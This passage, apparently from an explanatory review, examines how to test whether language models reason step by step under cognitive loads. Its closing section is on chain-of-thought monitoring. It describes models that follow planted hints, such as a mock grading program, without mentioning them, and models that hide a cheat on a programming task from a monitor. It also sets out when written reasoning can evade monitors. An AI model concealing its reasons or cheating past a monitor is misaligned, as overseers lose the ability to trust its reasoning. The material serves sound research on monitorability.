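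Zhao and colleagues conclude that CoT reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the range of problems a model was trained on. That is a broad conclusion to draw from models that had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and were trained only on strings of letters. Training a model on three pairs of operations does little to teach it that operations can be combined freely. Zhao and colleagues did find similar trends after training two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same kind of task. They acknowledge that it is hard to say how unfamiliar a problem is to a commercial model, because its training data is secret.

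Their paper also has an example from a large model. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, a Gemini model correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year, then answered that it was a normal year. A reporter for The Decoder put the same question to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the article *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, and both got it right. One question isn't conclusive, but the result is a reason not to treat an older model's mistake as a permanent limit.

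### A task that blocks shortcuts

One way to defend the argument is to use problems that no shortcut can solve. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed such a task in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, based on a hidden list of terms. Each row of data is a string of zeros and ones. A term is active in a row if the row has a 1 in the term's own position and in three others out of a set of 12. The row's label is 1 if an odd number of terms are active and 0 otherwise. The model gets the beginning of the list and 32 labelled rows, and has to find the next term. This requires working out which known terms are active in each row and cancelling their effect on the label.

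The number of known terms is the depth of the problem. Koplow and colleagues also simulated solvers that ignored the known terms, the new rows, or part of this information, and all of them failed from a depth of 31 onwards. Random guessing succeeds once in 220 attempts. These are the results for two models from 2026 that reasoned in writing, with and without the ability to run code:

| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
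|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Taking away code is a load too, and the loss grows with depth, as the argument predicts for step-by-step work.

The simple formula even gives roughly the right numbers. About half of the known terms have a 1 in their own position in any given row, so a model that checks those terms in all 32 rows makes about 240 checks at a depth of 15, 2,000 at 127 and 4,100 at 255. If each check has a 99.83% chance of being right, the model should solve 66%, 3% and 0.1% of the problems at those depths. The calculation is rough because a model may not need every row and may work in a different way.

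The models could solve the deep problems with code, so they evidently could find a correct method but had trouble carrying it out without code. Koplow and colleagues tested this on two small Qwen models. After solving one step with a program, the models had to solve the next without running any code. Their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, even though the successful program was still in the prompt and they had three chances to revise their answer.

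This is good evidence that working through steps produces a growing decline. But we can attribute the decline to the steps only because Koplow and colleagues had already ruled out the shortcuts, which the curve alone could not do. The evidence is also weaker at a depth of 15, where the models did well without code, because a solver with incomplete information has some chance of succeeding there.

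### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, is the best-known attempt to judge reasoning by how it declines. It tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

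Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models that write out long reasoning with similar models that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did about as well or better. On medium ones, long reasoning helped a great deal. On large ones, both kinds of model scored close to zero. Near the size where scores collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

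A constant error rate per step would produce most of this pattern. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, their scores differ by 8 points at two steps and 54 at forty, and by 500 steps both scores are below 1%. A constant error rate doesn't explain why the models without long reasoning sometimes did better on the smallest puzzles, or why the models with long reasoning wrote less on the largest.

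The collapse also looks more sudden than it is because each added disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of its moves right, no matter how many it has already made, would have these scores:

| Disks | Moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

On a graph with the number of disks on the horizontal axis, this model seems to stop reasoning somewhere between six and nine disks, though the model itself has not changed.

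In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) use the sharpness of a decline as their test. They hypothesized that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, while pattern matching should fail abruptly. They found abrupt failures in nine kinds of puzzle and concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. But the paper also gives the formula for a constant error rate and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. By that formula, a model that carries out the steps with occasional mistakes should also fail abruptly.

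The two ways of reading a curve can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), a small model trained on block-stacking puzzles solved 84%, 84% and 75% of puzzles at three sizes larger than any in its training. Utsho and colleagues would count this gentle decline as evidence of reasoning. Someone who expects a reasoning model to lose more accuracy as the number of steps grows might take the first two scores, which are equal, as a sign of a shortcut.

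#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that Apple's experiment measured other limits besides reasoning. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) A model needs about ten tokens to write one move, so 64,000 tokens are enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with only 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen also cited a response in which a model stopped listing moves to keep its answer from getting too long. Apple's scoring counted such a response as a failure.

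Lawsen concedes that the limit can't explain the main result, because most models failed before they reached nine disks. Lawsen suggests that they stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the models made illegal or wrong moves long before the end. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40. A model that stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list, so these errors look much more like failed execution. The revision also removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

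Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, was correct. In this puzzle, pairs made up of a person and their agent have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, yet Apple had marked models wrong for not finding one. The revised version leaves out these sizes. The finding still holds at smaller sizes, since the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and three pairs need only 11 crossings.

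Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. This shows that they knew the method, but they could have recalled it, since the program is a textbook exercise. Apple had earlier found that when the prompt included the method, so that the models only had to follow it, they failed at about the same point as they did without it.

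These results suggest that the models knew how to solve the puzzle but couldn't carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues regard that as a failure of execution, not reasoning. The models were reasoning, though unreliably, by the looser of the two standards discussed earlier, but under the stricter one, following given instructions isn't a test of reasoning.

Failures on River Crossing are harder to explain as bad execution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had hardly seen larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. River Crossing also requires more choices at each move. Either way, the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

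#### What later models do

Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps a model could take in a single response. The prompt listed common words, each with a number, and the model had to add up the numbers for a sequence of those words. They looked for the longest sequence on which a model was right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under the simple formula, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps means getting 99.99% of the steps right.

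Later models also got further than others on the puzzles Utsho and colleagues used, but no model was best at all of them. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems through the sixth level, while most other models failed from the third level on. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. Utsho and colleagues take the lack of transfer between puzzles as another sign of pattern matching, but people who are good at logic problems can't necessarily solve Rubik's Cubes either.

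A system can also avoid the collapse without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system handled each move in a separate call to a model and chose among several answers by vote. If a million correct moves proved that a model reasons, the models that failed at nine disks might have passed with a different set-up. The paper leaves it to philosophers to decide whether this is really reasoning.

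### When the model changes its method

The argument also assumes that a model works the same way with or without a load, and at every length. Apple's results give a reason to doubt this. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with twelve it failed before move 50. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the last peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the solution for ten. A model that followed the same procedure equally reliably in both cases should have reached move 50 just as often. The larger puzzle must have changed how the model worked, perhaps by leading it to write less or guess at a pattern.

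A model's accuracy can also change over the course of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models the words one at a time and asked for the running total without written reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first total right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier totals to contain more or fewer errors. Models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones, but Qwen3 models with written reasoning did not show this effect. Banning the CoT therefore also makes a model's earlier mistakes more likely to cause new ones.

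A decline that doesn't fit *q*^*k* can still come from one unchanging method. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks and found that a constant, independent error rate fitted badly. They propose that small errors in attention build up until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy is

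1 − e^(−1/(*rk*²)),

where *k* is the length of the task and *r* measures the noise. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gives 63% at 100 would give 80% and 40% at the other two lengths. Their curve therefore stays high for longer and then drops more steeply. It fitted a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the prompt contained the method and the disks had shuffled labels, so that a memorized list of moves wouldn't help.

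The curve failed completely only for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors followed no regular pattern as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. Their new prompt avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure. The results then fitted the curve. An experimenter can therefore address the worry about changing methods by prescribing one and checking that the model follows it, but the result then applies to the prescribed method, which may not be the one the model would have chosen.

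Errors may also cluster at a few steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) ran each move of a puzzle as a separate request, with the current position and the method in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of coloured pieces swap places, it made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time once there were 12 pieces on each side. GPT-5.2 also got some moves wrong more than half the time with 15 pieces on each side. Different models mostly struggled with different moves.

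With 12 pieces on each side, Checkers Jumping takes 168 moves. If a model gets one particular move wrong 60% of the time, it can solve at most 40% of the puzzles, even if it gets every other move right. Accuracy would then fall abruptly at the size where that move first appears. The drop would have little to do with the number of steps, or with a lack of room, since each request covered only one move.

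A load might even make a model switch from working step by step to using a shortcut. Suppose *q* is normally 0.99, but under a load the model uses a shortcut that is right 60% of the time at every length. The load then lowers its accuracy by 38 points at two steps, 30 at ten and 22 at twenty. Someone who saw the loss shrink as problems got longer, and a flat line under the load, would wrongly conclude that the model had been using a shortcut even without the load.

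### When a load makes no difference

Accuracy that doesn't decline is no easier to interpret. If a model does as well without a CoT as with one on chains of five steps, it may be using a shortcut, or it may be carrying out the steps in its layers, as GPT-6 Astra apparently can. Which explanation is more likely depends partly on the model. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models from 2025 couldn't add up more than six words without a CoT. If one of them had stayed accurate at twenty, it would have been natural to suspect a shortcut.

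But even that task can be done with fewer dependent steps than it seems to need, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, and so can the chain of sums. A load test could therefore give the same flat line for a model that merges the operations and one that guesses from the wording, even though only the first uses the whole problem to compute the answer.

The load may also be too weak to produce a measurable decline in a strong model. If it doubles the error rate per step from 0.1% to 0.2%, accuracy on twenty steps goes from 98% to 96%. An experiment with a few hundred problems could easily miss that difference.

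Making the chains longer helps somewhat, because a model that does the steps internally should eventually run out of layers. But a learned shortcut may also fail on chains of unfamiliar length, so a decline in accuracy could again have two explanations. Changing a value the shortcut would ignore is more useful. If the chain of sums starts with 5 instead of 4, the correct answer changes from 36 to 39, but a model that guesses from the later operations would give the same answer to both.

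### Reading a pattern of results

A growing loss is stronger evidence of reasoning when a shortcut would be less likely to produce one. Suppose reasoning and a shortcut seem equally likely at first, and reasoning would produce a growing loss 90% of the time. If a shortcut would do so 60% of the time, seeing the loss raises the probability of reasoning only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the task blocks most shortcuts, so that one would produce the loss only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why a growing loss on Koplow and colleagues' task is better evidence than a steeper curve on a familiar puzzle.

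The table lists common patterns, what could explain each, and what an experimenter could try next.

| Result | Explanations it leaves open | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The load costs more on longer problems | Each step becomes less reliable; a shortcut works less well on unfamiliar lengths; longer answers hit an output limit | Compare familiar and unfamiliar problems with the same number of steps, and count unfinished answers |
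| The load removes the same share of correct answers at every length | The load disrupts reading or the format of the answer; a shortcut needs the same resource | Include the extra material but tell the model to ignore it |
| The load makes no difference | The model uses a shortcut; it does the steps in its layers; the load is too weak | Change an early value that a shortcut would ignore, look for intermediate results inside the network, and try a stronger load |
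| Accuracy is flat under the load but falls with length without it | The model switches to a shortcut under the load; the load leaves it guessing | Prescribe one method, check the written steps, and compare accuracy with chance |
| Accuracy collapses at a certain puzzle size | Small errors add up over many more steps; the model stops early; one move is especially hard; the model changes its method | Plot accuracy against the number of steps, find the first error, and test each step separately |
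| Accuracy recovers when the model can run code | The model knows the method but can't carry it out reliably; it recalls a standard program | Use a new puzzle for which no standard program exists |

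## Designing a load experiment that can be interpreted

An experimenter can deal with many of the doubts about declining accuracy before collecting any data. The hypothetical experiment below uses the chain of sums to show how. Most of its parts come from published work.

### The task

Here is a short version of the problem:

*Blick adds 5. Dorv multiplies by 3. Tamf adds 8. Wesk multiplies by 7. Prull adds 6. Zindle multiplies by 9. After each step, keep only the last two digits. Start with 4, then blick, dorv, tamf, wesk, prull, zindle. What is the result?*

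The running values are 9, 27, 35, 45 (the last two digits of 245), 51 and 59. A program makes up new words and numbers for every problem, so a model can't have learned what "blick" does. The starting number is random, and the multipliers are always 3, 7 or 9. With those multipliers, different starting numbers below 100 always lead to different answers, so a model that ignores the starting number will be right only about once in a hundred problems. This leaves little room for shortcuts, though a model could still merge operations, in which case it would be using all of them. Keeping only the last two digits also stops the arithmetic from getting harder as the chain gets longer.

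In the full version, every prompt lists 24 steps, and the question asks for the number after step 2, 6, 12 or 24. This keeps the prompts equally long, but a question about step 2 comes with 22 steps the model doesn't need. The main comparisons should therefore be between conditions that ask about the same step.

The control is a lookup question about the same list, such as "How much does *tamf* add?" The model has to find a definition but doesn't have to track a running value. If a load hurts lookups as much as it hurts chains, it is probably interfering with reading or with the format of the answer.

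### Six conditions

| Condition | What the model gets | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoT | More room than its longest CoT in a pilot test | The unloaded case |
| No CoT | Room for a number and nothing else | Full CoT |
| Filler | Meaningless text as long as its usual CoT, then room for a number | No CoT |
| Capped CoT | Half the length of its usual CoT, then separate room for the answer | Full CoT |
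| Second task | Full CoT, plus a chain of links between words to follow | Same material, no second task |
| Same material, no second task | Full CoT and the same links, with an instruction to ignore them | Full CoT |

"Usual" means the median length of the model's own finished CoTs for that number of steps. Suppose a model writes 12 tokens per step, so two steps take 24 tokens and 24 steps take 288. A 150-token cap on every problem would leave the short chains intact and cut the longest ones roughly in half. The loss would then grow with the number of steps because of how the experimenter set the cap.

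The second task is set to a fixed share, such as 60%, of what the model can handle with no other task, as in Dai and Fan. The experimenter has to measure that capacity on the second task itself, which Dai and Fan had not done for the three open models that almost never solved the rows and grids. They also had to exclude GPT-5.6 Terra, because its measured capacity was so low that 60% of it was hardly a load. The last condition works like the sums that models could ignore in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*.

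### Predictions before results

Before running the experiment, the experimenter writes down what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model works out the chain in writing | Banning the CoT costs more on longer chains and very little on lookups, and filler wins back less than half of the loss |
| The layers can do several steps | No-CoT accuracy stays high for two steps, and perhaps six, before it falls |
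| The second task competes with the steps | The second task costs more than the ignored material, and the difference grows with the number of steps |
| A load only disrupts reading or answering | Lookups lose as much as chains |

"Less than half" is an arbitrary threshold, but the experimenter can't move it after seeing the results. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off and recorded 16 predictions before the relevant analyses. Eleven held, one held partly and four failed. One of the four required a value above 0.625, and the result was 0.624. It would have been easy to count that as a success if the threshold hadn't been recorded in advance.

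### Unfinished answers

A token limit that is too low can create an effect or hide one. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is correct because the car has to be there. Without written reasoning, however, the model recommended walking 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the instructions before the question.

With reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model was wrong 45% to 95% of the time, so reasoning seemed to help. Jo then read the 35 reasoning responses that contained no recommendation and found that 31 had run out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every response finished, and the model with reasoning was also wrong 85% to 100% of the time.

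Each unfinished response in that experiment reduced the number of wrong answers by one, but in the chain of sums it would count as an error. The same mistake would therefore make written reasoning look worse than it is.

A generous limit doesn't always solve the problem. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens and recorded how often eight models reached the limit. These are the lowest and highest rates in each group for three sets of mathematics problems:

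| Problems | Four models with reasoning | Four models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.3% to 0.6% | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| AMC competition | 1.7% to 4.2% | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| AIME competition | 7.9% to 11.4% | 0.3% to 6.8% |

An average over all the problems would hide the AIME figures. In the chain experiment, unfinished answers would probably also be most common on the longest chains, and could be mistaken for the growing loss that the experimenter is looking for.

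A pilot test can help set the token limit if its problems are a random sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tried a limit of 6,144 tokens on eight science problems, and all 32 responses finished, but in the main run 29% of responses hit the limit. The eight problems had been the first on the list, and responses to the others were 1.7 times as long. Bahuguna had registered predictions for the main run and paid for it, but refused to score it because the responses that finished were no longer a fair sample.

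The refusal followed from a rule that two conditions are comparable only if the model answers about equally often in both. Althoubi adopted the rule with a tolerance of two percentage points, fixed in advance, and all ten comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning passed. In the chain experiment, the rule could apply separately at each number of steps. In the capped condition, the limit is meant to interrupt the reasoning, so the model needs separate room for an answer to keep the answer rate up. The budget formula from the discussion of caps can then distinguish the CoTs that finished from those that didn't.

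### Checking that reasoning is off

The no-CoT condition is reliable only if reasoning is actually turned off. Dai and Fan checked this by counting reasoning tokens in 90 pairs of measurements, each from one model with reasoning on and off. They excluded eight pairs because the provider had ignored the request to turn reasoning off, and five more because the model had used no reasoning tokens in either setting. This left 77 pairs for their comparison.

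Leaving the reasoning setting out of a request doesn't reliably prevent reasoning. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports 140 such requests in which the model reasoned anyway. An outdated setting can also fail. According to *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Google replaced the numerical reasoning budget with named levels in Gemini 3, and a request that contains only the old budget runs at the default level without an error message.

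Some models don't allow reasoning to be disabled, as *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found with GPT-6 Astra. An outside tester would have to tell such a model to answer immediately, and would then have to discard any response that used reasoning tokens. But reported token counts can be unreliable. In the same study, 892 replies from Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped at the length limit, although the service reported as few as three output tokens for some of them, so the researchers couldn't rule out hidden computation.

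A model can also reason in its visible answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 12,506 tokens per AIME problem with reasoning switched off, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes responses in which the block reserved for reasoning is empty and the reasoning appears in the answer.

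Further training can strengthen this tendency. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, studied small models given extra training with reasoning switched off. As the models got better at mathematics, their internal activity and their writing became more like those of the same models with reasoning on. When Liu and Honavar pushed the activity back towards its original state, much of the improvement disappeared. They estimate that the shift accounts for 42% to 79% of the gain in the nine trained versions that both improved and shifted in this way. A rise in accuracy with reasoning "off" may therefore come partly from reasoning that has moved into the answer.

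The safest no-CoT condition uses an open model that the experimenter runs directly. The experimenter begins the reply with "Answer:" and allows only the few tokens needed for a two-digit number.

### Judging the text

Judging whether a CoT is faithful is harder than checking its sums. In the hint test described earlier, for example, someone has to decide whether the CoT acknowledges the hint.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much this decision matters by classifying the same CoTs in three ways. The CoTs came from 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had changed their answer to match a hint. A list of 38 keyword patterns classified 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the patterns missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, classified 69.7% as faithful.

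The choice also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the patterns and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%).

Most of the disagreement came from what counts as acknowledging a hint. A CoT might mention that a professor suggested B and then argue for B on other grounds. The patterns count the mention, whereas Young had asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint was a reason for the answer. For hints where someone suggests an answer, the patterns gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's judgments gave 53.9%.

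Similar overall rates can also hide disagreements about individual CoTs. For hints that exposed information about the grading, the two methods gave rates of 80.6% and 77.7% but disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 CoTs. The results also depend on which text the experimenter searches. In the companion study, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) found by keyword search that about 87.5% of CoTs acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers.

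An experimenter can define "acknowledges" in advance, test the judge against human labels, and report results from more than one judge. Jo first used keyword rules to decide what Qwen3-8B had recommended, but dropped them when they disagreed with human labels on 20 of 32 new cases. Jo then used a language model, which had to agree with human labels at least 95% of the time and did so on 62 of 64 cases.

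### The scale of a loss

Suppose a load lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% on lookups and from 60% to 50% on 12-step chains. Accuracy falls by more percentage points on the chains (10 against 5), but the error rate doubles on lookups and rises by only a quarter on chains.

Log-odds account for this. The log-odds of an accuracy *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is the *x* in the S-shaped curve from earlier sections.

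| Task | Accuracy | Loss in points | Log-odds | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 95% → 90% | 5 | 2.94 → 2.20 | 0.75 |
| 12-step chains | 60% → 50% | 10 | 0.41 → 0 | 0.41 |

On this scale, the load reduces performance more on lookups than on chains. A third scale reverses the order again. Under the earlier formula *q*^*k*, the natural measure is the share of correct answers that remain correct under the load, which is 95% for lookups and 83% for chains.

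Althoubi nearly drew a false conclusion for this reason. On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers instead of a single answer raised accuracy by 3.5 points in models without reasoning and 1.1 points in models with it. But the models with reasoning were already right about 96% of the time, so they had little room to improve. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains were almost the same, at 24.9% and 25.0%.

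The experimenter should choose the scale beforehand, based on the explanation being tested, and also report the plain percentages. A better remedy is to make the two tasks equally hard without a load. If both start at 80% accuracy and the load lowers one to 75% and the other to 60%, the second loss is larger on any scale that rises with accuracy. Longer lists and more similar words would make the lookups harder, but perhaps not hard enough. The three models Dai and Fan tested on lookups found the right entry at every table size they tried, up to 1,000.

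### How many problems to use

The result that matters most is a difference of differences: the fall in accuracy on 12-step chains minus the fall on lookups. It combines four measured accuracies, each with its own sampling error. If every accuracy is near *p* and each group has *n* separate problems, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(4 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 400, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.84 / 400), or about 9 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems, so with 1,600 per group it is about 4.5 points.

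| Problems per group | Margin of error | Difference the experiment would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±12.7 points | 18 points |
| 400 | ±9.0 points | 13 points |
| 1,600 | ±4.5 points | 6.4 points |

The full design has five kinds of question (four chain lengths and the lookup) and six conditions. Each model therefore gives 12,000 answers with 400 problems per group, or 48,000 with 1,600.

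Using the same problems in every condition, as Gupta and colleagues did, narrows the margin because a problem that is hard without a load tends to be hard with one. If correctness on each problem has a correlation of 0.5 across conditions, the margin with 400 problems shrinks from 9 points to about 6.

The experimenter should use new chains rather than repeat the same questions, because repeats are much less useful. Eight attempts at each of 50 problems also produce 400 answers, but if the model gets some problems right every time and others wrong every time, those answers contain little more information than 50 would, and the margin is closer to 25 points than to 9. Althoubi, who had eight answers to every problem, therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling whole problems.

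## What load results mean for monitoring a model's reasoning

Developers who monitor a model want to know whether its chain of thought (CoT) would reveal misbehavior. Real misbehavior is rare and hard to label, so researchers often use a harmless substitute, the hint test described earlier.

### Hint tests

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that planted cues could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models also often left out cues that had changed their answers.

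METR describes how Anthropic ran the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers added clues to questions the model had got wrong. One clue was a mock grading program that accepted only answer A, and another was a remark that a Stanford professor favored A. If the model then answered correctly, the researchers assumed it had used the clue. It mentioned the clue in 60% of such cases when the clue was the professor's opinion, and never when it was the grading program.

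Some of the correct answers may have been luck. METR gave the same model 198 multiple-choice science questions twice, without hints. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. A hint test would have counted those 16 as cases where the model used a hint and didn't mention it. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model normally gets right, with hints that point to wrong answers.

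All these hints are easy to use. A model can copy the letter A from the prompt in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need a CoT to follow the hint. A CoT that leaves out such a hint is therefore weak evidence about misbehavior that takes planning.

### When the work has to appear in the text

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model can leave less out of its chain of thought when the task is harder. If the model can reach its answer in one forward pass, its written reasoning may be post-hoc and need not include the real reason for the answer. But if the behavior needs more computation than one forward pass allows, the model has to do some of the work in its chain of thought, where a monitor can see it.

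One experiment gave Gemini models hard science questions with two kinds of hint. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. A complex hint gave the wrong answer as a calculation, such as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. Here X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, and the remainder is 2, which stands for option C. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. Complex hints barely increased how often the models chose the hinted answer, and when the models did follow one, they often wrote out the calculation.

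Korbak and colleagues make a similar argument and point out two gaps in it. A model that has to write down some of its reasoning may still leave out the incriminating part, and it is unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 questions that it could answer correctly at least half the time. This requirement roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints, presumably because a model is more likely to use a hint when it can't answer the question without one.

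The measure of concealment was the share of responses that followed a hint without acknowledging it, minus the share that gave the same answer without a hint. With simple hints, it ranged across the eleven models from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and fell to 0.05 for GPT-5.5.

There were exceptions. Qwen3.5-122B still had a figure of 0.17 with complex hints, although its hints were a different type from the other models'. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it nearly always showed the calculation. GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 had concealed so little with simple hints that they had hardly any room to improve.

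The results fit the argument by Emmons and colleagues, but they also fit another explanation. A model might be able to decode a complex hint but be less inclined to use it after reasoning about it explicitly. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

#### How much a model needs the text

Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed a CoT to decode a hint. They define necessity as

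accuracy with a CoT − accuracy without a CoT.

If a model decodes a type of hint correctly 98% of the time with a CoT and 28% without one, the necessity is the difference, 0.70. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so necessity can't go much above 0.75.

The tests of CoT necessity covered five types of hint at three levels of difficulty. With a CoT, nearly every model could decode nearly every hint, so differences in necessity came almost entirely from accuracy without one. Most models could solve small logic puzzles without a CoT, but GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo 3 needed one for the harder puzzles. Most models also needed a CoT for hints that involved multiplying long numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8's necessity was never above 0.12.

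One multiplication hint required finding the remainder when 42,098 × 4,657 is divided by 4. Only the last two digits of each number affect that remainder, so a model can get the right answer without multiplying the long numbers. A model that uses this shortcut may not need written steps, even though the task appears to require them. Developers therefore have to measure whether written steps are necessary for each model and task.

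Dhoot and colleagues found no tendency for models to leave out their working more often when they could decode the hint without a CoT. We would expect such a tendency if models showed their working only because they had to. For every pairing of a model with a type of hint, the model followed the hint without showing the decoding at most 30% of the time, even where the CoT was hardly necessary.

Much of this openness was evidently habit. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that current training reinforces it but warn that it might not survive training against a monitor. Developers can use the habit to monitor today's model but have less reason to rely on it in the next one.

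### A necessary CoT that leaves out a cause

Bürger and colleagues think the division into necessary and unnecessary CoTs is too coarse, because a model may need a CoT for its main task but not for what the monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the ones before it. The examples in this table, adapted from theirs, concern a model that cheats on a programming task.

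| Level | What the model needs the CoT for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is easy, and so is the cheat |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to write to discover that the task is too hard, but the cheat is obvious |
| 2 | Processing what the monitor is looking for | The possibility of cheating affects the reasoning about the task, but no passage is specifically about cheating |
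| 3.*m* | At least *m* forward passes in a row, mainly about what the monitor is looking for | The cheat itself needs a long plan |

At level 1, a CoT could contain pages of necessary reasoning about the task and nothing about the cheat.

#### A score for what the CoT mentions

To test monitoring at these levels, Bürger and colleagues started from the minimum influence of a detail, calculated as in the earlier example. If a model gives an answer with probability *p*₁ when the detail is in the prompt and *p*₀ when it isn't, that minimum is

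*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

They then looked at the CoTs that led to the answer and found the share, *a*, that treated the detail as a reason. The monitorability score is *a* / *R*, with a maximum of 1.

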